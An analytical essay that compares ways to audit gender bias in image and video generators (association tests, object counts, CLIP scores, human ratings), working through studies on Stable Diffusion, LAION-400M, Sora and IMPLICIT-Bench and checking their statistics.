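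T2IAT would do no better than the simple count on the street pictures, because the scores of the men and the women would largely cancel. An association test can detect the handcuffs if the auditor uses the pictures of men and women as the targets and pictures of criminal and law-abiding scenes as the attributes. Suppose handcuffs raise a picture's association with crime by 0.04 and nothing else affects the score. The men then average 0.0144 higher than the women, and the standard deviation of all 100 scores is about 0.0166, so d is about 0.87. Real pictures differ in many other ways, which would widen the spread and lower d.

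Neither T2IAT nor MCAS tested gender and crime in this way, so the evidence on crime comes from other kinds of study. Most of those studies did not measure generated pictures of men and women.

### Objects, layouts and the default man

A simple way to look for gender-to-context bias is to change the gender word in a prompt and list what else changes in the picture. *Analysing Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models using Object Detection* (Mannering, 2023) used 50 vague templates, such as "Things owned by a", each completed with "man", "woman", "boy" or "girl". Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL·E mini each drew five pictures per prompt, which gave 500 pictures for male words and 500 for female words per model. Matching prompts started from the same random noise. An object detector, YOLOv3, then listed the objects it found in the pictures.

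| Object | Stable Diffusion, male | Stable Diffusion, female | DALL·E mini, male | DALL·E mini, female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 38 | 5 | 33 | 5 |
| Handbag | 7 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Baseball bat | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Knife | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Bowl | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Mannering lists knives and baseball bats among the objects that Stable Diffusion gave to men, and handbags and bowls among those it gave to women. The evidence for a gender difference is very strong for ties and fairly good for handbags. But if knives were equally likely for both genders, a split at least as uneven as the observed 6 to 2 would occur 29% of the time. The figure is 15% for bowls and 7% for bats, and with 60 kinds of object in the full list, a few uneven splits are bound to occur by chance. In DALL·E mini, knives appeared more often with women. The study is therefore weak evidence that image generators tend to give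 men weapons, since the Stable Diffusion result for knives is based on only eight of them, some of which may have been for cooking.

The sample is too small to reliably detect gender gaps in rare objects. Knives appeared about 1.2 times per hundred pictures for male words and 0.4 times for female words. An auditor would need roughly 2,000 pictures of each gender to have an 80% chance of confirming a gap of that size.

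Taken together, the objects do differ by gender (p = 0.000009 for Stable Diffusion and 0.04 for DALL·E mini). Mannering treats the p-value as a measure of how biased a model is and suggests that OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias may explain the weaker result for DALL·E mini, but DALL·E mini is an independent imitation that OpenAI did not make. Mannering acknowledges that a p-value also depends on how many objects the detector finds, and the detector found far fewer in DALL·E mini's pictures.

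Sample size is much less of a problem in *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2023). The team collected about 73,000 neutral sentences, mostly photo captions containing "person" or "people", and made a feminine and a masculine version of each. They then generated about 234,000 pictures with each of three Stable Diffusion models, using the same starting noise for the neutral, feminine and masculine versions of a sentence.

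The team computed a bias score for each object. When there are equal numbers of masculine and feminine prompts, the score is the share of the object's appearances that come from masculine prompts. The handcuffs in the invented example would score 20/22, or 0.91. With captions from one photo collection, Stable Diffusion 2.0 scored 0.91 for "baseball team" and 0.86 for "golfer", but 0.25 for "meal", 0.22 for "salad" and 0.11 for "family". The longer journal version, *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* (2025), shows that some of these scores change little from one caption collection to another. Suits scored 0.98 with captions from three collections and 0.96 with those from a fourth.

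The differences came mainly from objects that the prompt did not name. Wu and colleagues divided the objects by whether the prompt named them. For example, a prompt about young women having a picnic in a park names the park, but the generator might add a basket or grass. The unnamed objects differed significantly by gender in every set of prompts, while the named ones did not in most sets. Users who name the objects they want are therefore less likely to see gender differences in those objects. An auditor testing whether the generator tends to put handcuffs on men would need to leave handcuffs out of the prompt.

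The study's best-known result, which Wu and colleagues sum up as "person = man", is that neutral pictures resemble the masculine versions more than the feminine ones. This held for every measure, model and set of prompts. One of the measures, structural similarity, compares local patterns of light and dark, so it responds to layout. With one set of captions, Stable Diffusion 2.0's neutral pictures averaged 0.571 against the masculine versions and 0.543 against the feminine ones. The objects followed the same pattern, with similarities of 0.425 and 0.382.

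That summary may be right, but the result does not establish gender-to-context bias. If the word "person" usually produces a man, the neutral pictures will resemble the masculine ones because both show men, possibly in suits and ties. A count of men and women would detect the same default. An auditor could test whether the setting is also masculine by default by taking only the neutral pictures that show women and checking whether their backgrounds look more like those in the masculine or the feminine pictures.

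The object counts also depend on the detector. Wu and colleagues checked 100 pictures whose prompts contained 346 nouns. The detector listed only eight things that people could not see, but it missed many that they could. It missed "woman" most often, in ten cases. If a detector recognizes objects less reliably next to women than next to men, its errors will look like bias in the generator.

Auditors can also mistake the effect of a job for the effect of gender. *ContextBias* tested four newer generators and found that welders still had gloves and bakers still had aprons in places unrelated to the job. Mechanics were men in at least 94% of the pictures, and nurses were women in 99%. If an auditor pools such pictures and counts tools by gender, the generator will seem to give men mechanics' tools because they are men, even if it would give a female mechanic the same ones. The study varied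 the scene but not the person's gender, so it didn't test whether the generators would give men and women in the same job the same tools. To separate the two effects, an auditor counting traits within each gender has to hold the job fixed.

### Traits such as friendliness and power

Traits such as honesty are harder to count than ties because they aren't visible in a portrait. In *A Friendly Face*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023) therefore put the trait in the prompt and recorded who appeared. They asked for portraits of, for example, "a threatening person" or "a friendly person". The adjectives formed 16 pairs of opposites from a social psychology model that sorts stereotypes along three dimensions: agency (powerless to powerful), beliefs (conservative to progressive) and communion (cold or dishonest to warm and sincere).

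In October 2022 the team used Midjourney v3, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 12 pictures each per adjective, plus 24 each of "a person". The three researchers themselves labeled the gender, skin color and age of every person pictured. They had written down predictions based on surveys of North American stereotypes. For gender, they expected more men for words high in agency and for words low in communion.

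| Prediction | Midjourney | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| More men for high agency | Confirmed | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| More men for low communion | Confirmed | No significant difference | Confirmed |

Three of the six gender predictions held. Midjourney drew more men for "dominating" and "dishonest" and more women for "powerless" and "likable". DALL-E 2 drew more men than women at both ends of all three dimensions, although it leaned towards women for the words "alternative" and "traditional".

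Some of the team's predictions about skin color and age were wrong. The team expected darker skin for words low in communion, but DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion drew significantly lighter skin for them. "Threatening" was one of the words that contributed to this result in both systems. The team also expected older people for warm and sincere words, but the generators tended to draw younger ones. One stereotype appeared in all three systems, which mostly drew "a poor person" as a man with darker skin.

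Fraser and colleagues call their results preliminary, which fits their small samples. With 12 pictures per adjective, a generator that draws men and women equally often will produce a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 about 15% of the time, so results for single adjectives are uncertain. Each end of a dimension has up to 72 pictures, but these come from only six adjectives, and pictures for the same adjective are not independent.

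Comparing opposite adjectives can also hide a shared gender default. Stable Diffusion drew mostly women for plain "person" but leaned towards men overall when prompts included adjectives, pleasant or not. A test that only subtracted the result for "unfriendly" from the result for "friendly" would miss this, for the same reason that T2IAT's S can miss a male default common to careers and families.

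*A Friendly Face* studies stereotyped traits by counting men and women. It measures context-to-gender bias, with an adjective as the context, so it does not show whether the women in a balanced set of portraits look friendlier than the men.

### Crime words in the training data and in CLIP

The largest study of gender and crime examined the photographs that models learn from. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, which developers have used to train several versions of CLIP. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labeled the people in it in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. Their copy had about 376 million of the images because some were no longer online. They used an object detector to draw a box around each person and discarded every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because gender labels become unreliable at that size. This left 199,931,986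 people in 107,545,236 images.

To label each person's gender, the team ran three vision-language models on a sample of three million boxes. It built a training set of 100,000 boxes from those on which the models agreed, using four labels: male, female, mixed and unclear. For the rare "mixed" label, agreement between two models was enough. The team then trained a smaller classifier on this set and used it to label everyone else. Two people checked 648 of the classifier's labels and found no case where it had confused a man with a woman. It sometimes assigned a gender to a person who was mostly hidden, apparently based on their clothes.

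About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. The team then selected captions containing any of 63 crime words, such as "burglar", "fraud" and "arrest", and kept the images with a clear gender. Men's share of these images was 57% higher than their usual share. If that usual share is between 50% and 55%, as the box counts suggest, men appear in roughly 79% to 86% of these images.

This is a strong association, but it doesn't show that the captions describe men as criminals. A caption with "arrest" may belong to a photograph of a police officer, a lawyer or a victim. The list also includes "battery", which on the web usually means the kind in a phone. Since men commit most crimes, accurate news captions would produce some of the same imbalance.

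The captions also differ in tone. Among captions that were not neutral, a word-based scoring program rated 33% of those for men and 21% of those for women as negative. But a program that detects hateful language flagged more of the captions for women, often because they were sexual. Whether the captions portray men or women worse depends on which kind of negative portrayal the auditor measures, and a single pair of poles such as "pleasant" and "unpleasant" would make the kinds hard to tell apart.

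Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether CLIP had learned the same associations. For a word c, they compared its text embedding with photographs of women (F) and of men (M):

d(c) = [mean of cos(x, c) over F − mean of cos(y, c) over M] / standard deviation of cos(w, c) over F and M together

A negative value means that CLIP places the word closer to men. The team computed this for 59 of the crime words and for 42 personality traits from a 2012 psychology study, leaving out words that appeared in fewer than 100 captions. It compared the results with the difference between how often each word occurs in captions for women and in captions for men. Every crime word except "felony" leaned towards men in both the captions and CLIP, as did most of the personality traits.

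That last result gives us reason to doubt that a score of zero is neutral. Girrbach and colleagues observe that CLIP tends to lean towards men even for social categories that appear about equally often with men and women in the data. A male lean for "burglar" is therefore weak evidence of a special tie between men and crime until we know how far CLIP leans for an ordinary word such as "client". The 57% figure doesn't have this problem, because it is measured against men's usual share.

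However, earlier work on CLIP supports the same conclusion. Girrbach and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which CLIP sorted 10,000 photographs of faces into categories and put men in the crime-related ones more often than women. When it labeled photographs of members of the US Congress, the lower-confidence labels included "mobster" for men and "nanny" for women. The results depended heavily on which categories were available, since adding "child" greatly reduced the harmful labels for young people.

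Within the crime words, and within the traits, the correlation between how strongly a word was tied to men in the captions and in CLIP was positive but low. The team attributes this to the small number of words, but a small sample makes a correlation imprecise, not necessarily low. For crime, a likelier reason is that nearly all the words lean toward the same gender, which leaves little variation to explain.

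The paper's main result, that a straight line predicts 60% to 70% of gender bias from the data, concerns a different and much larger set of words. These are mostly social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and 2,261 of them come from one earlier study of image search. For CLIP, the line accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between words, depending on which photographs represented men and women. The team also counted men and women in pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 generated from prompts such as "A picture of a sailor". The line accounted for 64% of the variation in version 1.1 and 63% in version 1.4. Both versions learned from parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B, which the team expects to resemble LAION-400M.

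The figure "60% to 70% of gender bias" describes only how well the data predicts the differences between words, not how much bias would disappear if the captions were balanced. If a generator added ten percentage points of men to every role, the fitted line would shift but fit exactly as well as before. Stable Diffusion may be doing something similar, since it still produced mostly men for many roles that appear mostly with women in the data.

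It helps to state where the team measured each result, because readers could easily take them all as evidence about generated pictures of criminals.

| Result | Training data | CLIP | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime words go with men | Men's share up 57% | Nearly every word | No separate result |
| Personality traits go with men | Most traits | Most traits | No separate result |
| Data predicts differences between social roles | (used as the predictor) | 57% to 71% of variation | 63% to 64% of variation |

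CLIP also associates faces with character traits. In a 2024 study that Girrbach and colleagues review, Wolfe and colleagues compared 43 CLIP models with human ratings of 1,004 faces. The models had learned many human first impressions, including who looks trustworthy, and some of these had carried over to Stable Diffusion. In another study in the review, Hausladen and colleagues varied one feature at a time in artificial faces and found that changing the expression can affect CLIP's associations more than changing the age.

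*Stable Diffusion Exposed* found that smiles appear more often with feminine prompts, so an association test might score generated women as friendlier mainly because they smile more. A study of bias in CLIP would need to control for smiling, but in an audit of the generator the extra smiles are part of the bias.

### Faces edited to suggest a criminal record

*Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) comes closest to directly testing how image generators depict criminality. Its title refers to the discredited practice of judging character from faces. The researchers asked OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and the open model Qwen to edit portraits from a pool of 1,002 computer-generated images, with roughly equal numbers of men and women. The prompts named a race and asked for the person to look as if they did or did not have a criminal record.

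The team then trained a classifier to tell the "criminal" pictures from the "innocent" ones. If a model drew both the same way, the classifier would be right about half the time. On the first attempt it was right about 97% of the time for OpenAI's model, but this was because the model had added mugshot backgrounds and police placards. Datta and colleagues therefore changed that prompt to forbid text, signs and mugshots. They also tried a second prompt, asking for a thriller character who turns out to be innocent or to have a criminal record.

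| Model | Direct request, mugshots banned | Thriller character |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86% | 87% |
| Gemini | 77% | 71% |

The classifier did no better than chance at separating two batches of "criminal" pictures or two batches of "innocent" ones. The OpenAI and Gemini models therefore draw people with a criminal record somewhat differently from innocent people, even apart from the placard. Qwen barely does, since the classifier was right 54% of the time for a direct request, even without the ban on mugshots, and 61% of the time for the thriller.

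The study doesn't establish what the difference consists of. It could be a scowl, a scar, a hooded top or dim lighting. In a related experiment on sexual orientation, the team cropped the pictures to the face, and the classifier did about as well as it had without cropping. The study reports no such check for criminality. It also used no human viewers, to avoid asking people to judge criminality from faces.

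The study also doesn't report the crime results by gender, so it can't support a claim that generators make men look more criminal than women. To test that claim, an auditor could adapt the study's method by training the same kind of classifier on the edited portraits and then running it on ordinary pictures, such as those of the people on the street at night. If it labeled many more of the men than the women as "criminal", the generator would be giving men more of the look it gives people with a criminal record. The auditor would first have to check that the classifier doesn't simply react to beards or short hair.

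### What counting can still do

Defenders of counting have a good reply to much of this criticism. To test whether a generator associates crime with men, they can ask it for "a criminal" a few hundred times and count the men and women in the images.

The images for such a count may already exist. Girrbach and colleagues generated 742,000 images for their study of social categories and planned to release them. One of the two word lists used for the prompts has a section on criminal justice, so the collection probably includes images for several crime words.

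Choosing a target would be harder than counting. If the target is equal numbers of men and women, a generator that draws 80% men for "a criminal" has a large bias. If the target is the real proportion of men among criminals, it might have almost none, but the auditor would have to decide whether to compare the pictures with people arrested, convicted or in prison. Who is in each of these groups depends on what police and courts do as well as on who commits crimes.

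Counting also works for gender-to-context bias. Mannering counted objects for each gender, as did Wu and colleagues, and the same method would be enough to detect the handcuffs in the invented example. Most of the evidence here about generated pictures, as opposed to training data or CLIP, comes from counts. The objection that counting misses stereotypes therefore applies only to auditors who count just the people.

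A count within each gender needs enough people of both. If a generator draws 97 men and 3 women for "a criminal", three women are too few to show much about how it portrays female criminals. The auditor can ask for "a female criminal" instead, but some generators still draw men, and the auditor has to leave those pictures out.

The auditor also has to know what to look for. The standard version of YOLOv3 recognizes 80 kinds of object, including knives and baseball bats but not handcuffs or guns, so Mannering's set-up would not have flagged the street pictures. Newer detectors accept any word as a search term, and a vision-language model can answer the question "Is this person in handcuffs?" for thousands of pictures at little cost, but neither helps with a detail that nobody thought to ask about. An embedding captures such details without a list of them, if the encoder picks them up, and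 the auditor can then look through the highest-scoring pictures and decide what to count.

Some differences are hard to list even after an auditor notices them. A man and a woman may stand empty-handed on the same street in identical coats, and only the man may look dangerous. An auditor could ask viewers to rate how threatening each person looks, then compare the average ratings for men and women. The arithmetic is still simple, but the ratings depend on the viewers' own stereotypes. An association score doesn't require viewers, but it is useful only if the encoder's scores for how dangerous people look are close to viewers' judgments.

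## Whether association scores match what people see

Wang and colleagues compared T2IAT's scores with the judgments of three university students. The students looked at 20 pictures for each concept, all generated from the neutral prompts, and judged whether each picture was closer to pleasant or unpleasant (for flowers, insects, instruments and weapons) or to male or female (for the other concepts). Every published percentage is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each picture was given a single verdict, probably by majority vote. The paper does not report how often the students agreed with one another.

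| Test | Students chose "pleasant" or "male" | Gap | S | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 100% and 15% | 85 points | 0.033 | 1.492 |
| Instruments and weapons | 90% and 5% | 85 points | 0.015 | 0.528 |
| Science and arts | 75% and 30% | 45 points | 0.019 | 0.193 |
| Careers and family | 75% and 40% | 35 points | 0.026 | 0.639 |

The students' judgments and T2IAT's scores match in direction for all four differences, but much less in size. The students saw a slightly wider gap for science and arts than for careers and family, whereas d is more than three times as large for careers and family as for science and arts.

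The association test and the students disagree most clearly about science. T2IAT found no significant difference between science and arts, but the students judged 15 of the 20 science pictures closer to male, compared with only 6 of the 20 arts pictures. If the pictures are independent, a gap that wide would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues themselves remark that almost all of their sample pictures for science and careers show boys. The three students therefore seem to have noticed a difference in 40 pictures that the association test did not detect in a larger set.

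The students had to choose male or female even if a picture showed only a hand with a test tube, so they weren't simply counting men and women. Someone who thinks of science as male might choose "male" for that reason alone. That would be an error in a count, but it is closer to the right standard for T2IAT. Wang and colleagues want the test to capture associations beyond the gender of the person shown, which makes the mismatch over science harder to excuse.

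Wang and colleagues sum up the comparison with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two scores rank every pair of items in the same order and −1 if they rank every pair in opposite orders. They found a value of 0.55 and conclude that the scores "can properly represent human's perceptions". This value is consistent with ranking all eight concepts so that 21 pairs are in the same order, 6 are in the opposite order, and one is tied. Two unrelated rankings of eight items would agree at least that well only about 4% of the time.

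But 16 of the 28 pairs compare pleasantness with maleness, such as how pleasant flowers are with how male careers are, which means little. Ranking the four tests by the gap between their two concepts avoids this problem, but the agreement then nearly disappears. Leaving out the tie between flowers and instruments, d matches the students' order for three of the five pairs of tests, and S for two. Four tests are too few to be conclusive, but they don't support the paper's conclusion. The students also judged no pictures from the skin-tone test, where a human comparison would have been most useful.

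*'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023) reports a larger check of CLIP similarity. Ghosh and Caliskan used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 50 pictures for each of 136 prompts, such as "a front-facing photo of a person". To compare two prompts, they paired every picture from one with every picture from the other and averaged the cosine similarity over the 2,500 pairs. Pictures of "a person" had an average similarity of 0.64 to pictures of "a man", 0.59 to "a woman" and 0.41 to "a person of nonbinary gender".

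The researchers also compared the pictures by eye and sorted each comparison into one of five categories, from "very similar" to "very dissimilar". These categories matched ranges of cosine similarity well. For example, comparisons labelled "very similar" mostly scored between 0.63 and 0.80, and those labelled "somewhat similar" between 0.51 and 0.63. The paper reports an agreement of 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It does not explain how the researchers chose the cut-offs, and choosing them to fit the human labels would inflate the agreement.

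This is decent evidence that CLIP similarity follows overall resemblance, but much weaker evidence about gender. Each category is at least 0.10 wide, while the difference between "man" and "woman" is 0.05 and T2IAT's two gender results are 0.019 and 0.026. A person's judgments could match CLIP's scores on every category and still contradict them on every difference that small.

Ghosh and Caliskan also didn't label the pictures by gender, to avoid misgendering faces. We therefore can't tell from their results whether the similarities of 0.64 and 0.59 come from a set with 60% men or 95%. A count would be especially useful for exceptions such as Egypt. Pictures of "a person from Egypt" were much closer to pictures of Egyptian women (0.61) than to pictures of Egyptian men (0.44). The generator may have drawn mostly women for that prompt, or its pictures of Egyptian men may have been unusual in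 some way.

### Sora's doctors and engineers

The recent test most similar to T2IAT uses videos instead of pictures, and its human raters did count men. In *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora*, from January 2026, Sun, Saxon and colleagues manually entered prompts into OpenAI's video generator and collected 3,660 five-second videos, in 122 sets of 30. For people, the prompts had the form "A video of the face of a nurse on a gray background". The team ran 20 frames from each video through CLIP's image encoder and averaged the results into one embedding.

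The Video Embedding Association Test (VEAT) applies WEAT's formulas to these embeddings. A single-category version, SC-VEAT, scores one occupation at a time, without a second concept to subtract:

d = mean association score of the occupation's videos / standard deviation of those scores

A positive d means the videos are closer to videos of men than to videos of women. The comparison videos show plain faces on the same gray background, generated from the prompts "the face of a man" and "the face of a woman". T2IAT would instead compare doctors with male doctors and female doctors.

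VEAT reproduced the familiar preferences for flowers over insects (d = 1.54) and for instruments over weapons (d = 1.18). SC-VEAT's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with human ratings of how pleasant ten kinds of scene are. The team picked five scenes that people find very pleasant, such as lakes, and five that they find very unpleasant, such as garbage dumps. Replacing the ratings with just "pleasant" or "unpleasant" gives the same correlation, so it shows that SC-VEAT got the direction right for ten extreme cases, but not that it measures how pleasant or unpleasant a scene is. People rated war and tumors almost equally unpleasant, but their SC-VEAT scores were −0.93 and −0.23.

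The main result for gender is that SC-VEAT's scores for 17 occupations correlated at 0.93 with the share of men in each occupation in the United States. Its scores for six Nobel Prizes and the Turing Award correlated at 0.88 with the share of male laureates.

Sun and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompts that asked for unbiased output without stereotypes. The scores moved towards women whatever their starting point. Scores for occupations associated with men ended up between −0.2 and 0.2, which the paper treats as neutral. Scores for nurses and elementary school teachers already leaned towards women and moved further from zero, and the score for the Nobel Peace Prize went from −0.10 to −0.26 with one version of the sentence. If the scores are right, adding such a sentence to every prompt would reduce the bias for some jobs and increase it for others.

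But the scores can't always be right. Human raters saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos for each of three jobs (doctor, engineer and software developer), yet d stayed below 0.5. The main text describes all three scores as small or medium leans towards men, but the appendix gives doctors a d of −0.04, which leans very slightly towards women. If the score depended only on the gender of the person shown, 28 men in 30 videos would give a d of about 1.7, and a d of 0.5 would mean about 22 men.

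This also makes the correlation of 0.93 weaker evidence that the scores are valid, because it compares the scores with the workforce instead of the videos. Women make up 36.7% of American doctors, so a low score for doctors fits the labor statistics even though nearly all the doctors in Sora's videos are men. Correlating the scores with the count of men in each set of videos would be more helpful. The raters counted the men for every occupation and award, but the paper reports only that the scores and counts agreed on the direction of the bias wherever it was significant.

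The debiasing result has the same weakness. The score can evidently be near zero even with 28 male doctors, so a score near zero doesn't show that the extra sentence made Sora draw as many women as men. The paper doesn't report how many men and women appear in the videos made with that sentence.

The team also made 30 videos from more natural prompts, such as one about an airline pilot talking to air traffic control. Three raters agreed on the gender of every person, and the results were consistent with the earlier scores. This is good evidence that Sora's defaults persist in busier scenes. It doesn't show that CLIP scores would still work there, because the team compared the new raters' labels with the scores of the old, plain videos.

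### How a white coat can cancel a man

Sun and colleagues blame clothing, glasses and other things that come with a job. The comparison videos show ordinary men and women, presumably without white coats. If the women in them wear lighter clothes than the men, a white coat will make any doctor look more like the women.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose two videos have a similarity of 0.600 when they differ in both gender and clothing. Matching gender adds 0.040, and matching clothing adds 0.035. The women in the plain comparison videos wear light clothes and the men wear dark ones.

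| Video | Similarity to plain men | Similarity to plain women | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctor in a white coat | 0.640 | 0.635 | +0.005 |
| Female doctor in a white coat | 0.600 | 0.675 | −0.075 |

With 28 male and 2 female doctors, the average score is about −0.0003 and d is about −0.02, as if Sora had no gender bias. Now suppose the comparison videos show male and female doctors, all in white coats.

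| Video | Similarity to male doctors | Similarity to female doctors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male doctor in a white coat | 0.675 | 0.635 | +0.040 |
| Female doctor in a white coat | 0.635 | 0.675 | −0.040 |

The coat now adds the same amount to both similarities, so it cancels out of the score. The average is about 0.035, and d is about 1.7.

In a test with real videos, Sun and colleagues replaced the plain faces with videos of "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", and d for doctors rose from −0.04 to more than 0.8. T2IAT has used matched prompts from the start, an advantage over SC-VEAT and the composite score of Mandal and colleagues.

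The new comparison shows that the plain faces were the problem, but it doesn't isolate the effect of clothing. Male and female doctors may also resemble the neutral doctors in age, lighting or expression. The appendix gives the new result only for doctors, so the low scores for engineers and software developers could have another cause. For example, ordinary variation between videos increases the standard deviation and lowers d even if the average score is correct.

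Stereotyped clothes are part of what an association test should detect, so not all clothing is a distraction. Matched prompts handle this fairly well because they cancel out the clothes that male and female doctors share and keep the ones that differ.

CLIP recognizes gender accurately in cropped faces, so recognition errors do not explain the result for doctors. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested it on 1,832 cropped faces with known gender labels from two recent image generators. CLIP was correct 99.9% of the time, slightly more often than the specialized classifier FairFace. Lyu and colleagues also found CLIP the most accurate of their detectors on clear pictures. To label a face, CLIP only has to match it more closely to one description than to the other, and cropping removes most of the clothes. An association score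 averages the sizes of the differences between whole pictures, so everything else in them affects the score too. If Sun and colleagues had used CLIP to count the men in close crops, they would probably have got the same answer as the raters.

CLIP seems less reliable for traits other than gender. In *EquiSteer*, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026) tested a method for making a generator's output more balanced, and measured body types in the same pictures with both CLIP and GPT-4o. They had found that GPT-4o's measurements agreed well with people's. The method reduced SDXL's departure from equal shares of slim, average and heavy people by 31% when measured with CLIP, but by 62% when measured with GPT-4o. For a second generator, SANA-1.5, the two figures were almost identical (41% and 42%). The disagreement on SDXL is a concern for association tests, because the main reason to use one is to capture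 more than gender.

Dong and Wang describe a compromise in which the auditor builds clusters of reference pictures for different genders and assigns each generated picture to the nearest cluster. This produces a count without using a classifier to label anyone's gender. In the invented example, this would work even with plain faces, because each male doctor still scores just above zero. But if matching clothing added 0.045 instead of 0.035, all 30 doctors would be counted as women.

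### How often generators follow gendered prompts

Matched prompts solve the clothing problem only if the generator follows them. The best evidence on this comes from IMPLICIT-Bench, which Dai and colleagues published in September 2026.

A language model wrote the benchmark's neutral, stereotypical and opposite prompts from pairs of sentences that people had written. Qwen-Image drew each prompt from three random starts, and the vision-language models Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 rated the pictures from 0 to 5 for how strongly they showed the stereotype. For each start, the team calculated

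lean = |neutral rating − opposite rating| − |neutral rating − stereotypical rating|

If the neutral picture gets a 4, the stereotypical one a 5 and the opposite one a 1, the lean is (4 − 1) − (5 − 4) = 2, so the neutral picture is closer to the stereotypical one. Dai and colleagues kept a scene if its average lean was positive according to either model. Requiring a positive average from both models would have left 978 of the 1,831 scenes.

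The defaults were measured with a different question, in which a model had to choose between the two attributes, such as man and woman, or answer "neither", without being told which was the stereotype. Qwen3-VL found the stereotype in 52.5% of the neutral pictures and its opposite in 5.4%. GPT-5.4, which was not used to select the scenes, answered "neither" more often, and found the stereotype in 37.0% and its opposite in 3.5%. Both models saw the stereotype about ten times as often as its opposite. These rates apply only to scenes selected for their bias.

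With explicit prompts, Qwen-Image followed 72.0% of requests for the stereotype and 48.1% of requests for the opposite overall. The gap depends heavily on the default.

| Neutral pictures showing the stereotype | Scenes | Stereotype requests followed | Opposite requests followed | Opposite requests that produced the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 667 | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
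| One or two | 398 | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
| All three | 765 | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |

These figures cover all kinds of attributes. In the 370 gender scenes, Qwen-Image followed both requests from the same random start only 53% of the time as judged by Qwen3-VL, and 44% as judged by GPT-5.4. T2IAT needs both sets of pictures to be right, but these rates don't directly measure how often the model draws a man instead of a woman. The benchmark's gender category also includes other contrasts, such as wealthy gentlemen and homeless gentlemen.

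The same caution applies to CLIP's agreement with the other models on the average direction in the gender scenes. Across individual pictures of all kinds, CLIP agreed with them only weakly. Agreement was higher where the evidence was stronger, with CLIP leaning towards the stereotype for 77.5% of the pictures that both Gemma-4 and Qwen3-VL had flagged, compared with 64.8% of those that only Gemma-4 had flagged and 54.7% of those that only Qwen3-VL had flagged.

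Twelve people also rated the pictures from 100 of the scenes. Their average gender ratings correlated at 0.89 with Qwen3-VL's and 0.85 with Gemma-4's. Nobody compared CLIP with these raters directly, but it probably agrees poorly with people about single pictures, since Qwen3-VL agrees well with people and CLIP agrees poorly with Qwen3-VL. This inference isn't certain, because the human comparison included stereotypical and opposite pictures, which are easy to tell apart, while the CLIP comparison concerned smaller differences among the neutral pictures.

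Newer vision-language models can also make mistakes like the one with the white coat. Qwen-Image drew a woman when given the prompt "a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall". People gave the picture an average of 0.42 out of 5 for the stereotype, but both vision-language models gave it a 4, apparently because they treated the trophies as masculine. Replacing CLIP with a better model would therefore not guarantee that the score matches what people see.

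### When a request for a woman produces a man

Qwen-Image draws a mover as a man even when the prompt asks for "a woman mover". Based on T2IAT's formula, the score for this case should be close to zero, but Dai and colleagues did not calculate it, and no experiment has confirmed it. The formula can also be used to derive the score when a generator ignores the gendered word only some of the time.

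Suppose again that only the gender of the person shown matters, that matching gender adds g to the similarity, and that m is the share of men in the neutral pictures. Let a be the share of men in the "man" pictures and b their share in the "woman" pictures. A neutral picture of a man then scores g × (a − b), and one of a woman scores the same amount with the opposite sign. The average is

average Asc = g × (2m − 1) × (a − b)

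If the generator follows every gendered prompt, a is 1 and b is 0, so the last factor doesn't change the score. For the movers, a, b and m are all 1, which makes the last factor and the score 0. The table shows cases between these two, with g = 0.08 and a = 1.

| Men in neutral pictures | Men in "woman" pictures | Average association score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0.016 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.043 |
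| 95% | 50% | 0.036 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.008 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

As a generator's default to men gets stronger, the score first rises and then falls. A generator that draws only men when the prompt doesn't specify a gender, and draws men nine times out of ten even when asked for a woman, scores half as high as one that draws 60% men by default and follows instructions. Using d would not reliably fix this. If only gender varied, the average and the standard deviation would shrink together and d would stay the same. In real pictures other things vary too, so d also shrinks.

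IMPLICIT-Bench suggests that the conditions for this failure are fairly common. In both Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3, requests for the opposite of the stereotype produced the stereotype more often where the default was stronger. The rates it found would shrink the association score, but not to zero. Only cases as extreme as the movers would bring it to zero, and those are the cases an auditor would most want to catch.

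The simplest protection is to count the men and women in the gendered pictures before calculating the score. The auditor could also divide the score by a − b to undo the shrinkage, but this would magnify small errors when a − b is close to zero. It would not work for the movers, because their a − b is zero. The auditor could still use plain faces of women as a comparison set, but then the movers' work clothes could distort the score.

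### Which method the disagreements favor

For the doctors, the count was right and SC-VEAT was wrong. The raters' answer doesn't depend on what the doctors wore, and a user who asked Sora for doctors would get almost all men. The derivation for movers also favors the count, because a viewer would see at once that every picture shows a man. The science test favors human judgment over T2IAT, but it doesn't necessarily favor a count, because the students may have responded to more than the people in the pictures.

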